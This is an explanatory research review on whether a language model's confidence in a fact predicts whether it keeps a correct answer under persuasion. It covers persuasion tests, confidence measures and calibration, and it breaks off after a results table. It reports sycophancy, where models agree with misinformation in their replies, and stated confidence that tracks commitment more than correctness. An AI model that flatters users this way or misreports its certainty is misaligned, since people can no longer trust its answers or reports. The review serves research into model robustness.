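# Do confidence and robust knowledge predict whether a language model resists misinformation?

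## What is being predicted, and why might confidence predict it?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Training stores facts in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model can answer many questions without a document or hint. These facts are called stored knowledge or, in most of the research literature, parametric knowledge. A model also receives the text in the conversation, including the user's messages, web pages that a search tool has fetched, and its own earlier replies. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) uses the term contextual knowledge for information that a model receives only when it is answering.

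What a model learned in training usually agrees with the text it is given. When they conflict, the model has to choose one answer, and it often chooses the text's, even if it answered correctly a moment earlier. The practical question is whether a measurement taken before the model sees the conflicting text can predict, for a particular fact, whether the model will keep its correct answer.

How often a model follows a text over its own knowledge depends heavily on the set-up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two well-known results. Models ignored the document about 47% of the time when Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a wrong name into an existing passage, but followed it about 96% of the time when Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent, purpose-written counter-evidence. The paper, a single-author preprint, also reports tests on five recent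 models, with differences just as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a false sentence for 99.1% of questions when the sentence came before the question, and for 85.1% when the model's own earlier answer was also in the conversation. On a smaller set of 100 questions, with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge, it followed the false sentence 7.6% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise finds that a conflict between the text and the model's knowledge barely affects performance on tasks that need little knowledge, but substantially harms it on tasks that need a lot. Because resistance depends on more than the fact itself, a fair test of any predictor has to hold the set-up fixed.

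### The persuasion test

The standard way to measure resistance to misinformation is the persuasion test. One question in Farm, a collection that Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built for this purpose in *The Earth is Flat because…*, is who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The experimenter first asks it with nothing else in the conversation and continues only if the model answers "Jonah". This filter matters because without it, the misinformation may only replace one wrong answer with another. This happened in many of Jeripity Venkata's cases, because he did not apply the filter and his five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly to begin with.

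The persuader then argues for a specific wrong answer, the false target (here "Noah"). The argument may be one bare assertion or several turns of invented evidence, claimed expertise or emotional appeal.

Then the experimenter asks the question again, because a model can concede the point in its reply to the persuader and still give the correct answer to the bare question. Xu and colleagues ask it after each turn in a side query, which they keep out of the conversation with the persuader. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, do the same with yes/no questions and read the answer from the probability of the first word.

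The model's first answer should leave no trace in the conversation, because a visible answer would itself change the outcome. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured this effect in Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, with two-option questions about the latitude of cities. When another (fictitious) model recommended the opposite answer, Gemma changed 85.0% of its answers if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. This report uses "prior commitment" for set-ups in which the model's own answer is already in the conversation. Their flip rates are not directly comparable with those from other set-ups.

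A careful test also includes a control conversation with no argument in it, because some answers change anyway. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and even irrelevant text can change an answer. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which an irrelevant passage displaced the answer learned in training in over 60% of cases.

The persuasion does not change the model's weights, so in a fresh conversation the model answers as it did before. The test measures the answer it gives while the persuader's text is in its context.

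### What counts as giving way

The main outcome is the flip rate, the share of correct answers that turn wrong during the test, which is calculated in two ways. Xu and colleagues divide the flips by the number of questions the model first answered correctly, while the formula that Huang and colleagues print divides them by all questions. Suppose a model first answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 30 of those answers turn wrong. The flip rate is 50% by the first formula and 30% by the second. The second formula can make a model that knows little look more resistant, because it has few correct answers that can flip.

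Many studies also report the turn at which the flip occurs. This distinguishes a model that yields to the first assertion from one that yields after four rounds of argument, though their final flip rates may be the same. Huang and colleagues report an average end turn of 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset, even though the conversation has only four persuasive turns. The average is this high because they code an answer that never changes as 6, so it depends on how many answers change as well as how late they change.

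A model may also abstain, by choosing "don't know" or hedging, instead of holding its answer or flipping to the false one. This can be common. DeepSeek V3 gave neither its own answer nor the false one in 25.5% of Jeripity Venkata's two-turn conversations, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the other four models. How resistant such a model looks depends on whether a study counts abstentions as resistance or as defeats.

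Finally, a model may agree with the misinformation in its reply but still answer correctly in the side query. Xu and colleagues call this sycophancy and found it at least once in roughly a quarter to nearly half of their conversations with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, depending on the dataset. Anyone scoring those replies directly would have counted many flips that had not happened, or had not happened yet.

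### Three candidate predictors

Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Consistency is how well the model's answers agree when researchers ask it the same question repeatedly (self-consistency), the same question in other words (paraphrase consistency), or questions about related facts (neighbour consistency). Frequency in training data describes what the model read rather than how it behaves. Few outsiders can count occurrences in the training data, so researchers usually use popularity instead, measured by the page views of the subject's Wikipedia article.

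These measures can easily give different results for the same fact, so they are not interchangeable measures of how well the model knows it. A model may give an answer a high probability under one wording of a question and give a different answer under another. It may also state a fact correctly every time but fail on related facts. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, and could still separate the facts whose neighbours it answered well from those whose neighbours it did not. Popularity is measured for the subject rather than the fact, so a famous politician's page has the same large readership whether the question is about his office or his father's name.

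Frequency does not guarantee uniformity either. For 450 questions, Jeripity Venkata compared the subject's page views with the number of edits to its entry in Wikidata, an open database of facts, taking few edits as a sign that sources state the facts about the subject in one stable form. The correlation was -0.002, effectively zero. The edit count is a crude measure because it covers the whole entry rather than the fact in question, but the result does not support the idea that facts about well-known subjects are more likely to have a single settled version.

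### Where the hypothesis comes from

The expectation that confidence protects against misinformation comes from research on people. In the Farm paper, Xu and colleagues cite a review by Ecker and colleagues (2022) for the idea that people are easier to mislead about a topic when they are less certain about it. Huang and colleagues cite Petrocelli and colleagues (2007), who split certainty about an attitude into knowing what one thinks and feeling that one is right, and found that each independently predicts resistance to persuasion.

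Eyewitness studies suggest why confidence might predict resistance to misinformation. Participants watch an event, read a description of it that includes false details, and then answer questions about what they saw. According to *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation*, some participants notice the discrepancy but still answer with the false details because they do not trust their own memories. *Reducing interrogative suggestibility* identifies this lack of confidence as one of the main reasons people give wrong answers even when they remember correctly.

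But people also go along with others for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Blame Conformity*, a study of co-witnesses, distinguishes people who are unsure and want to be right from those who knowingly repeat an error to be liked. Confidence should protect the first group but do little for the second. Something similar may apply to models. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences 96.0% of the time with its own answer in view, but only 11.8% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. He takes this to mean that the model defers to documents by default. If he is right, most of those flips had little to do with uncertainty, and no measure of uncertainty would have predicted them.

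### The Bayesian expectation

Probability theory gives the hypothesis an exact form. Express a belief as odds: a probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then says

new odds = old odds × (probability of the message if the answer is correct ÷ probability of the message if it is wrong).

If a persuasive message is 20 times as likely to appear when an answer is wrong as when it is right, seeing the message divides the odds that the answer is right by 20. How much the probability falls depends heavily on its starting value.

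| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.95 to 1 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.12 to 1 | 10% |

On a yes/no question, the model's answer flips when the odds fall below 1 to 1. This message flips all beliefs that start below about 95% and no others. The table also implies that small differences in starting confidence matter a great deal near 100%, where common measures have trouble detecting them. For example, if a model gives an answer 95% of the time, a set of 30 samples will all contain that answer about one time in five.

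The prediction rests on three assumptions, and each is open to doubt.

One assumption is that measured confidence is the real prior, meaning how strongly the model holds the answer before the message arrives. But the same probability can rest on different amounts of evidence, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate with a coin in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Someone who starts with no opinion about the coin and sees one head in two tosses expects heads with probability 0.5, and so does someone who sees twenty in forty. After four more heads, the first person moves to 0.75 and the second only to 0.54. In nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that 64 tosses carried as much weight as 9 to 151 new ones, depending on the model and on whether it had read the tosses one by one or as a count. These beliefs were set up inside the conversation and were not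 stored facts, so the result casts doubt on the assumption without refuting it. Stated confidence, the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is, has a separate problem. Kumaran (2026) concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it follows the model's attachment to an answer more closely than the chance that the answer is right.

Another assumption is that the same message is equally persuasive against every fact. In practice, false targets differ in plausibility. Jeripity Venkata drew false targets at random from answers of the same type, and one draw made an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model may reject that claim because it is absurd, even if it holds the right answer only weakly. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) cites earlier findings that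 the length, relevance and number of pieces of evidence also affect which side a model takes. If the messages against obscure facts happen to be more convincing than those against famous ones, confidence will appear to predict flips that are due to the messages.

The remaining assumption is that the model updates by Bayes' rule, which Kumaran and colleagues tested directly by telling Gemma 3 12B how accurate its adviser was. On a two-option question, an ideal observer switches exactly when its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so advice from a source that is right half the time should have no effect. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not on advice from such a source whenever its confidence was below 0.77. At adviser accuracies of 60% and 70%, the threshold was 0.92 and 0.96. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence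 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it about the right amount.

Models also depart from Bayesian updating when a claim is repeated. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that multiplying in dependent pieces of evidence counts the same evidence more than once, and a sentence repeated word for word adds almost nothing new. Yet in the Farm tests, repeating one false claim over three further turns multiplied the flip rates of ChatGPT and GPT-4 by 1.4 to 2.

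These failures are not equally damaging, because a predictor must above all rank answers correctly by how likely they are to change. A model that overreacts equally to every objection changes its answers more often than it should, but its least confident answers still change first. Kumaran and colleagues did find fewer changes of mind at higher confidence. The ranking could be wrong, however, if the measured confidence is not the model's real prior or if the messages are more persuasive for some facts than for others.

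### What a good predictor would show

The simplest evidence is a difference in flip rates between groups. For example, 10% of 500 correct answers given with high confidence might flip, compared with 40% of 500 given with low confidence. The odds of a flip would then be 0.67 in the low-confidence group and 0.11 in the high-confidence group, which gives an odds ratio of 6. Regression models extend this comparison to predictors that vary continuously. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, each one-unit increase in log page views multiplied the odds of following the false document by about 0.68.

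AUROC is a more demanding measure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fact that flipped had lower confidence than a randomly chosen fact that held, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the invented example, AUROC is 0.70. Even with an odds ratio of 6, someone who used this split to predict which particular facts are safe would often be wrong.

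Confidence can predict resistance only if both vary from question to question. In the baseline condition of Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.2-3B scored 4.3 out of 100 for robustness on general-knowledge questions, and when a model gives in on nearly every question, there is little variation to predict. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma's confidence, but that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A persuasion test includes only answers that were right at first, so the 0.88 doesn't measure how well confidence predicts which of them the model will keep.

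## How can a model's confidence in a fact be measured?

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes an internal state, turns that state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one token. Researchers can look for confidence at several stages: in the internal state, in the token probabilities, in the spread of answers over many runs, or in what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by the stage they measure. Each stage loses some of the information in the one before it, so the methods can disagree even about a single answer.

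An invented example illustrates most of the methods. A model gets the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Its first token is "Can" with probability 0.90, "Sydney" with probability 0.06 and "It" (the start of "It's Canberra") with probability 0.04. After "Can", it writes "berra" with probability 0.99.

### Answer probability

The raw answer probability is the product of the token probabilities, each taken after the tokens before it:

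p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 after token 1) × …

For "Canberra" this gives 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The calculation needs the token probabilities, which anyone running an open model can get. Some providers also return them for the few most likely tokens at each step.

Every extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1, so long answers score lower than short ones. The usual correction is the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

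length-normalised p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here it is the square root of 0.891, or 0.944. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction has little theoretical justification. They interpret it as assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

The length-normalised score is also no longer the probability of any event. Suppose that "It's Canberra" has four tokens and that the last three each have probability 0.99. The model would write this string about once in 26 attempts, yet its length-normalised score is 0.44. Almost all of the model's doubt about Australia's capital is in the first token, but the average also includes tokens that only finish a word or phrase, which are nearly certain and raise the score.

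### One answer in several wordings

A model assigns probability to a particular wording of an answer, so the probability of one wording can understate the model's confidence in the fact. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The figure for "Paris" alone suggests that the model is unsure, although it gives the right city a total probability of 0.9. The difference is smaller in the Canberra example, where the single word has a probability of 0.891 and the two correct wordings together have 0.93.

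*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures how much probability the answer options lose to other wordings. For each option, it subtracts the probability of the listed wording from the total probability of all synonymous wordings, then adds up the differences. This competition between wordings cannot change which option scores highest as long as the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. It can still distort the top option's score, which a study of confidence depends on.

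Multiple-choice questions prevent synonyms from sharing an answer's probability if the model answers with a letter, because each option has only one label. If the researcher scores the text of the options instead, synonyms still compete for probability. However, the score then depends on the alternatives in both cases. A model may give Canberra a higher probability when the alternatives are Perth and Darwin than when the alternative is Sydney. It may also pick the correct answer from a list when it could not have produced that answer unaided.

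### Self-consistency

Self-consistency measures a model's confidence in an answer without using probabilities from the model. The researcher asks the same question *m* times in separate conversations and calculates the share of responses that give that answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest a typical *m* of 20 in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*.

Suppose a model is asked the Canberra question ten times and answers "Canberra" eight times, "It's Canberra" once and "Sydney" once. Its self-consistency is 0.8 if only identical text counts as a match and 0.9 if answers with the same meaning also count. If the model answers without written reasoning, the second figure estimates the total probability of all wordings of the answer (here 0.93), so self-consistency and total probability should roughly agree. But ten samples are too few to tell 0.93 from 1, because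 even at 0.93 all ten answers would be some wording of "Canberra" almost half the time.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model picks one. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so every question would score 1. A misconception that the model repeats in every run also scores as high as a fact. A researcher needs paraphrase consistency to test rewordings, and neighbour consistency, whose published score is Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), to test related facts.

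### Entropy and semantic entropy

Entropy summarises how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) apply it to tokens in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They take the ten most likely tokens at each position, use base-10 logarithms so that the maximum is 1, and average the entropy over the answer's positions. For "Canberra", the first position has an entropy of 0.17 and the second 0.02, which gives an average of 0.10. Their Factual Robustness Score combines this average with the temperature at which the model stops answering correctly.

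Token entropy also counts a choice between two wordings as doubt. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, removes that effect in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times. In their tests, fewer than 20 samples were often enough.
2. A second, much smaller model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
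3. The researcher adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c* and calculates the entropy over the groups: SE = −Σ p(c) × log p(c).

In the Paris example, ordinary entropy is 0.94 and semantic entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A researcher who cannot access the probabilities can use the share of samples in each group instead. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls this variant discrete semantic entropy. For the ten Canberra samples, it is also 0.33, because nine fall into one group and one into another.

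The sorting step makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that the sorting was right for 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. A more serious limit is that entropy describes the question rather than an answer. A model that says "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once has the same entropy as one that does the reverse. Zhang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which depends only on the question, from confidence, which applies to a particular answer. Researchers can therefore use semantic entropy as a proxy for confidence only after checking which answer the model gives most often.

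### Asking the model

To measure stated confidence, researchers ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100 or to choose a phrase from a scale. Any model that can answer questions can do this, but the ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B for numerical ratings on one set of exam questions, more than 98% of the ratings were 100, so they were of little use for ranking the answers. Some researchers ask for the rating after the answer, some ask before it, and some let the model reason first.

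P(True) measures a model's confidence in a proposed answer. The prompt gives the question and the answer, and the model must reply with "A" for true or "B" for false. The score is the probability of the single token "A", which avoids the wording problem. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes a variant in which the prompt also shows other answers the model produced. This variant needs several worked examples to do well. In both versions, the model judges an answer, which is a different task from producing one. A model may give "Canberra" a high score when it is proposed, but still sometimes write "Sydney" when no answer is provided.

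### A linear probe

The internal state at each layer of a model is a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe is a formula that weights and adds those numbers to predict something about the answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averages the last layer's state over the tokens of the answer, rescales it to *h*, and fits weights *v* on answers that he has already marked right or wrong. The score is

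s = σ(v · h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe needs the model's weights and a set of marked answers. It can find more than the output shows. In tests by Liang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, a classifier that saw only the spread of sampled meanings separated right from wrong answers to PopQA, a set of factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.922. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.929, and adding hidden states to 0.965. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the whole gain was only from 0.893 to 0.907.

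A probe may learn something that correlates with correctness in its training questions, such as their topic, rather than correctness itself. Tran cites earlier findings that such probes transfer poorly between datasets.

### Nine scores for one answer

The Canberra answer now has scores from every method. The last three scores in the table are entirely invented, though they are arithmetically possible.

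| Measure | Score | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answer probability | 0.891 | Token probabilities |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.944 | Token probabilities |
| Average token entropy (0 = certain) | 0.10 | Probabilities of the rival tokens too |
| Self-consistency, identical text | 0.8 | Ten answers |
| Self-consistency, same meaning | 0.9 | Ten answers and a way to compare meanings |
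| Discrete semantic entropy (0 = certain) | 0.33 | Ten answers and a way to compare meanings |
| Stated confidence | 1.00 | One more question |
| P(True) | 0.78 | The probability of one token |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | The model's weights and marked answers |

A study that counted scores of 0.9 and above as high confidence would include this fact if it used length-normalised probability, stated confidence or self-consistency by meaning, but not if it used any of the other confidence scores. Two papers that report on "confident" answers may therefore be describing different sets of facts.

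When a provider hides token probabilities, researchers can still use stated confidence, self-consistency, discrete semantic entropy, and consistency across rewordings or related questions. They can also approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and calculating the share of "true" replies. Kumaran describes stated confidence as the only measure available for many widely deployed models, but repeated sampling also works for any user who can pay for the extra queries.

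Even when token probabilities are available, they are harder to use as a measure of confidence if the model reasons at length before it answers. Kumaran notes that such a model's uncertainty is spread along its reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token is almost always close to 1. For example, if the model has just written two paragraphs that conclude in favour of Canberra, the word "Canberra" is almost certain to follow. Sampling the whole reply again can reveal the uncertainty, because the reasoning may go differently.

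### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with confidence 0.99, of which 95 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.40, of which 30 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

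The gaps are 0.04 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.07. Many papers would print this as 7, in percentage points.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has higher confidence in 71% of pairs and the same confidence in 27%, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

AUROC and ECE can change independently. If the model halved every confidence score, AUROC would stay at 0.85 while ECE rose to 0.28. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.625, equal to its overall accuracy, ECE would be 0, the best possible value, but AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. A badly calibrated score can therefore still be a good predictor of which facts the model will maintain when it is given misinformation.

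### A good score for correctness can be a bad score for resistance

Nearly all research on these measures tests how well they predict correctness, but a measure can predict correctness well without predicting resistance to persuasion. In the same example of 200 answers, only the 125 right answers enter a persuasion test, 95 from the high-confidence group and 30 from the low-confidence group. If the persuader overturns 38 of the 95 and 12 of the 30, the rate is 40% in both groups. Confidence then predicts resistance with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85.

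The filter makes prediction harder, though it doesn't make a result this bad inevitable. It raises the share of answers in the high-confidence group from half to about three quarters, so most of the facts still in the test are similar on this measure. Liang and colleagues saw a related effect for correctness. As they removed the less confident answers, every type of measure became worse at finding the errors among the rest.

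In principle, a probe is one way around this problem, because researchers can train it on any label. They could train one to predict directly whether the model will give in to misinformation, but they would need to run a persuasion test to get the labels.

### How far the measures agree

Zhang and colleagues applied several confidence measures to the same answers in guessing games and quizzes where clues arrive one at a time. To calculate calibration error, they grouped the answers by how many clues the model had seen, rather than by confidence. On one quiz set, Llama 3.1 8B had an average error of 10.6 points for self-consistency, 51.0 for stated confidence and 50.4 for P(True). But in a city-guessing game, the error for self-consistency was 56.9 points with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

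Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's stated confidence measures something other than its chance of being right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, they fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's hidden states. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which would be 1 if they coincided and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

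In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so that figure alone is weak evidence. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. The model therefore seems to encode the two quantities separately. The scores can still be related across real questions, because hidden states can vary along both directions together.

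The result also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions from the differences between average states. The cosine between these directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in one reply. Researchers who collect the answer and confidence together may therefore get a different measure from those who ask for each separately.

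Kumaran compared models' confidence with their behaviour. A model answered a question and separately rated its confidence on a ten-step scale. It then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". It had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13. For token probability, the median difference was 0.02.

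That gap could arise even if confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will be a better predictor of whether it answers than of whether it is correct. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was correct (0.49). The test assumes that token probability captures most of the information a model has about its own correctness. That assumption is plausible for these four models, because token probability was the best signal of correctness he had.

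The assumption is less safe for models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested four of these models on up to four sets of questions each, and stated confidence again predicted the choice better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. But stated confidence now predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where he could compare the two measures.

On mathematics problems, Miao and Ungar found an ECE of 68 to 75 points for token probability, compared with 15 to 36 for stated confidence. This does not necessarily contradict token probability's good results elsewhere, because ECE depends on the size of the scores and AUROC on their order, and Kumaran had first rescaled his token probabilities using separate questions. The tasks also differ, since the mathematics answers came at the end of written working, where the final token is likely to have a high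 probability whether or not the working is right.

Kumaran did not try to persuade any model to change its answer, so his results don't show which measure predicts resistance. They do give a reason to keep considering stated confidence, because a score that tracks a model's readiness to stand by its answer might predict resistance better than one that tracks whether the answer is correct. However, he studied whether models would reply "I don't know", which doesn't require an alternative answer and so differs from switching to one that a persuader supplies.

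## Do facts answered with high probability resist persuasion better?

In most experiments that have checked, facts answered with high probability resist persuasion better on average. The link is much weaker for predicting which particular facts will resist, and some of it may come from how researchers built the questions.

The earliest evidence comes from Farm, which Xu and colleagues ran in September and October 2023. They drew 1,500 questions from three collections: BoolQ (yes/no questions), Natural Questions (short factual answers) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They kept only questions that GPT-4 could answer, made them multiple-choice and added a "don't know" option. GPT-4 also wrote the misinformation. Each conversation began with a bare false statement, followed by up to three more messages of a single kind: repetition, invented evidence, claimed expertise or emotional appeal.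 The conversation stopped once a side query showed that the model had changed its answer.

Xu and colleagues recorded the probability of the word "yes" or "no" in the first answers that two small open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5-7B, gave to the BoolQ questions, and plotted these probabilities by outcome. In both models, the answers that later flipped tended to have lower probabilities. Llama's answers that were retained or ended as "don't know" tended to have higher ones.

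These plots compare distributions for two models that are now three years old. Xu and colleagues did not calculate an AUROC or a flip rate for each level of probability, so the plots show the direction of the link between probability and resistance but not its strength. There were also few retained answers to compare. Llama first answered about 316 BoolQ questions correctly, and on average 83.0% of those answers flipped by the fourth turn, leaving about 54 retained answers for each kind of message.

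Among the answers the model kept, probabilities fell after the first message. After the fourth, more of them were at the low and high ends. Xu and colleagues compare the rise at the high end to the backfire effect in people, in which challenging a belief strengthens it. They suggest that rebutting a claim reinforces the model's answer, since the conversation by then includes the model's own replies.

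Farm also shows that models that know more tend to resist persuasion more, with exceptions. Llama-2-7B-chat answered more questions correctly than Vicuna-7B (58.0% against 50.9%) but was persuaded far more often. A difference between models does not establish that a single model resists persuasion better on facts it is confident about than on facts it is unsure of.

### When a document contradicts the model

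Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured the link in a test that used documents and no conversation. The model answered each question unaided, then once more with a single passage and an instruction to use it. The 1,294 questions covered drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Wu and colleagues altered the answer in each passage to varying degrees. For example, they multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and replaced names with a similar real name, an invented one or a comical one.

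Three of the six models Wu and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) gave access to token probabilities. For these, they sorted the answers given without the passage into ten equal ranges of length-normalised probability and fitted a straight line to the share of replies that followed the passage. The share fell as probability rose in all six subject areas, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, models follow the passage 18 percentage points less often when their original answer had a probability of 0.9 than when it had a probability of 0.5. At the shallowest, the difference is 4 points. Wu and colleagues relate the variation to subject matter, with confidence mattering more for dates than for news.

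The slopes measure more than resistance to misinformation. GPT-4o answered only 46.7% of the questions correctly without a passage, and Wu and colleagues do not say that they limited this analysis to correct first answers or to false passages. A model that replaces a low-probability wrong answer with the correct one from a passage has done well, but this would steepen the slope in the same way as replacing a low-probability correct answer with a false one.

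Answer probability also depended on the type of answer. GPT-4o's answers about sports records had an average probability of 0.498, and 62.8% were correct. Its answers about names averaged 0.847, but only 44.5% were correct. Pooling the subjects and labeling every answer above 0.8 "confident" would therefore mostly select answers by subject.

Wu and colleagues also varied the instruction. GPT-4 followed the passage more often, and its confidence made less difference, when they told it to follow the passage strictly than when they told it to use reasonable judgment. This fits the idea that some flips come from deference, because when a model is told to follow a text, its answer should depend less on its own confidence.

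Even so, the probabilities were useful. Wu and colleagues ranked GPT-4o's unaided answers by probability, and separately ranked the answers it gave after reading a passage. For each question, they kept whichever of the two answers ranked higher in its own list. On questions where either the model or the passage was right, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. But the share of cases where GPT-4o wrongly stuck to its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Restoring its own answers at random until this error rate reached the same 8.5% gave an accuracy of only 57.5%.

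### When another model disagrees

Kumaran and colleagues, whose comparison with an ideal Bayesian observer came up earlier, ran the most detailed experiment on confidence and changes of mind. They released it as a preprint in July 2025 and have since published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The numbers below are from the preprint.

In the first step, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence by the probability of the letter it chose, using 40,000 separate questions to rescale the probabilities so that they matched accuracy better. In the second step, Gemma received the question again with advice from a fictitious model and gave a final answer. The advice agreed with Gemma, disagreed or was blank, and came with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Gemma's first answer was either visible or replaced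 by "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

Higher initial confidence went with fewer changes of answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer and the advice was blank, the rate of change fell steadily as confidence rose. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rate stayed near its maximum up to a confidence threshold and then dropped sharply. Assuming a maximum rate of 100%, the steepest slope that Kumaran and colleagues fitted gives a fall from 86% to 14% as confidence rises from 0.1 below the threshold to 0.1 above it.

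High confidence still did not guarantee that the model would keep its answer. With an adviser of 70% accuracy, the threshold was 0.96, close to the maximum confidence of 1. On the fitted curves, the model would change even an answer with a confidence of 1 about a third of the time. With more accurate advisers, it changed nearly all its answers, and Kumaran and colleagues left those advisers out of this analysis because there was no variation left to explain.

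An ideal observer would protect confident answers much better. Against an adviser who is right 80% of the time, it would lower a confidence of 0.80 to 0.50, but a confidence of 0.99 only to 0.96. Gemma's losses of confidence did not follow this pattern. Kumaran and colleagues found the same overreaction to opposing advice in two other models:

| Model | Changed its answer after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Same, first answer visible | Loss of confidence relative to an ideal observer, first answer hidden |
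|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | No token probabilities |

GPT-4o and o1-preview answered a harder version of the task, with the two latitudes closer together.

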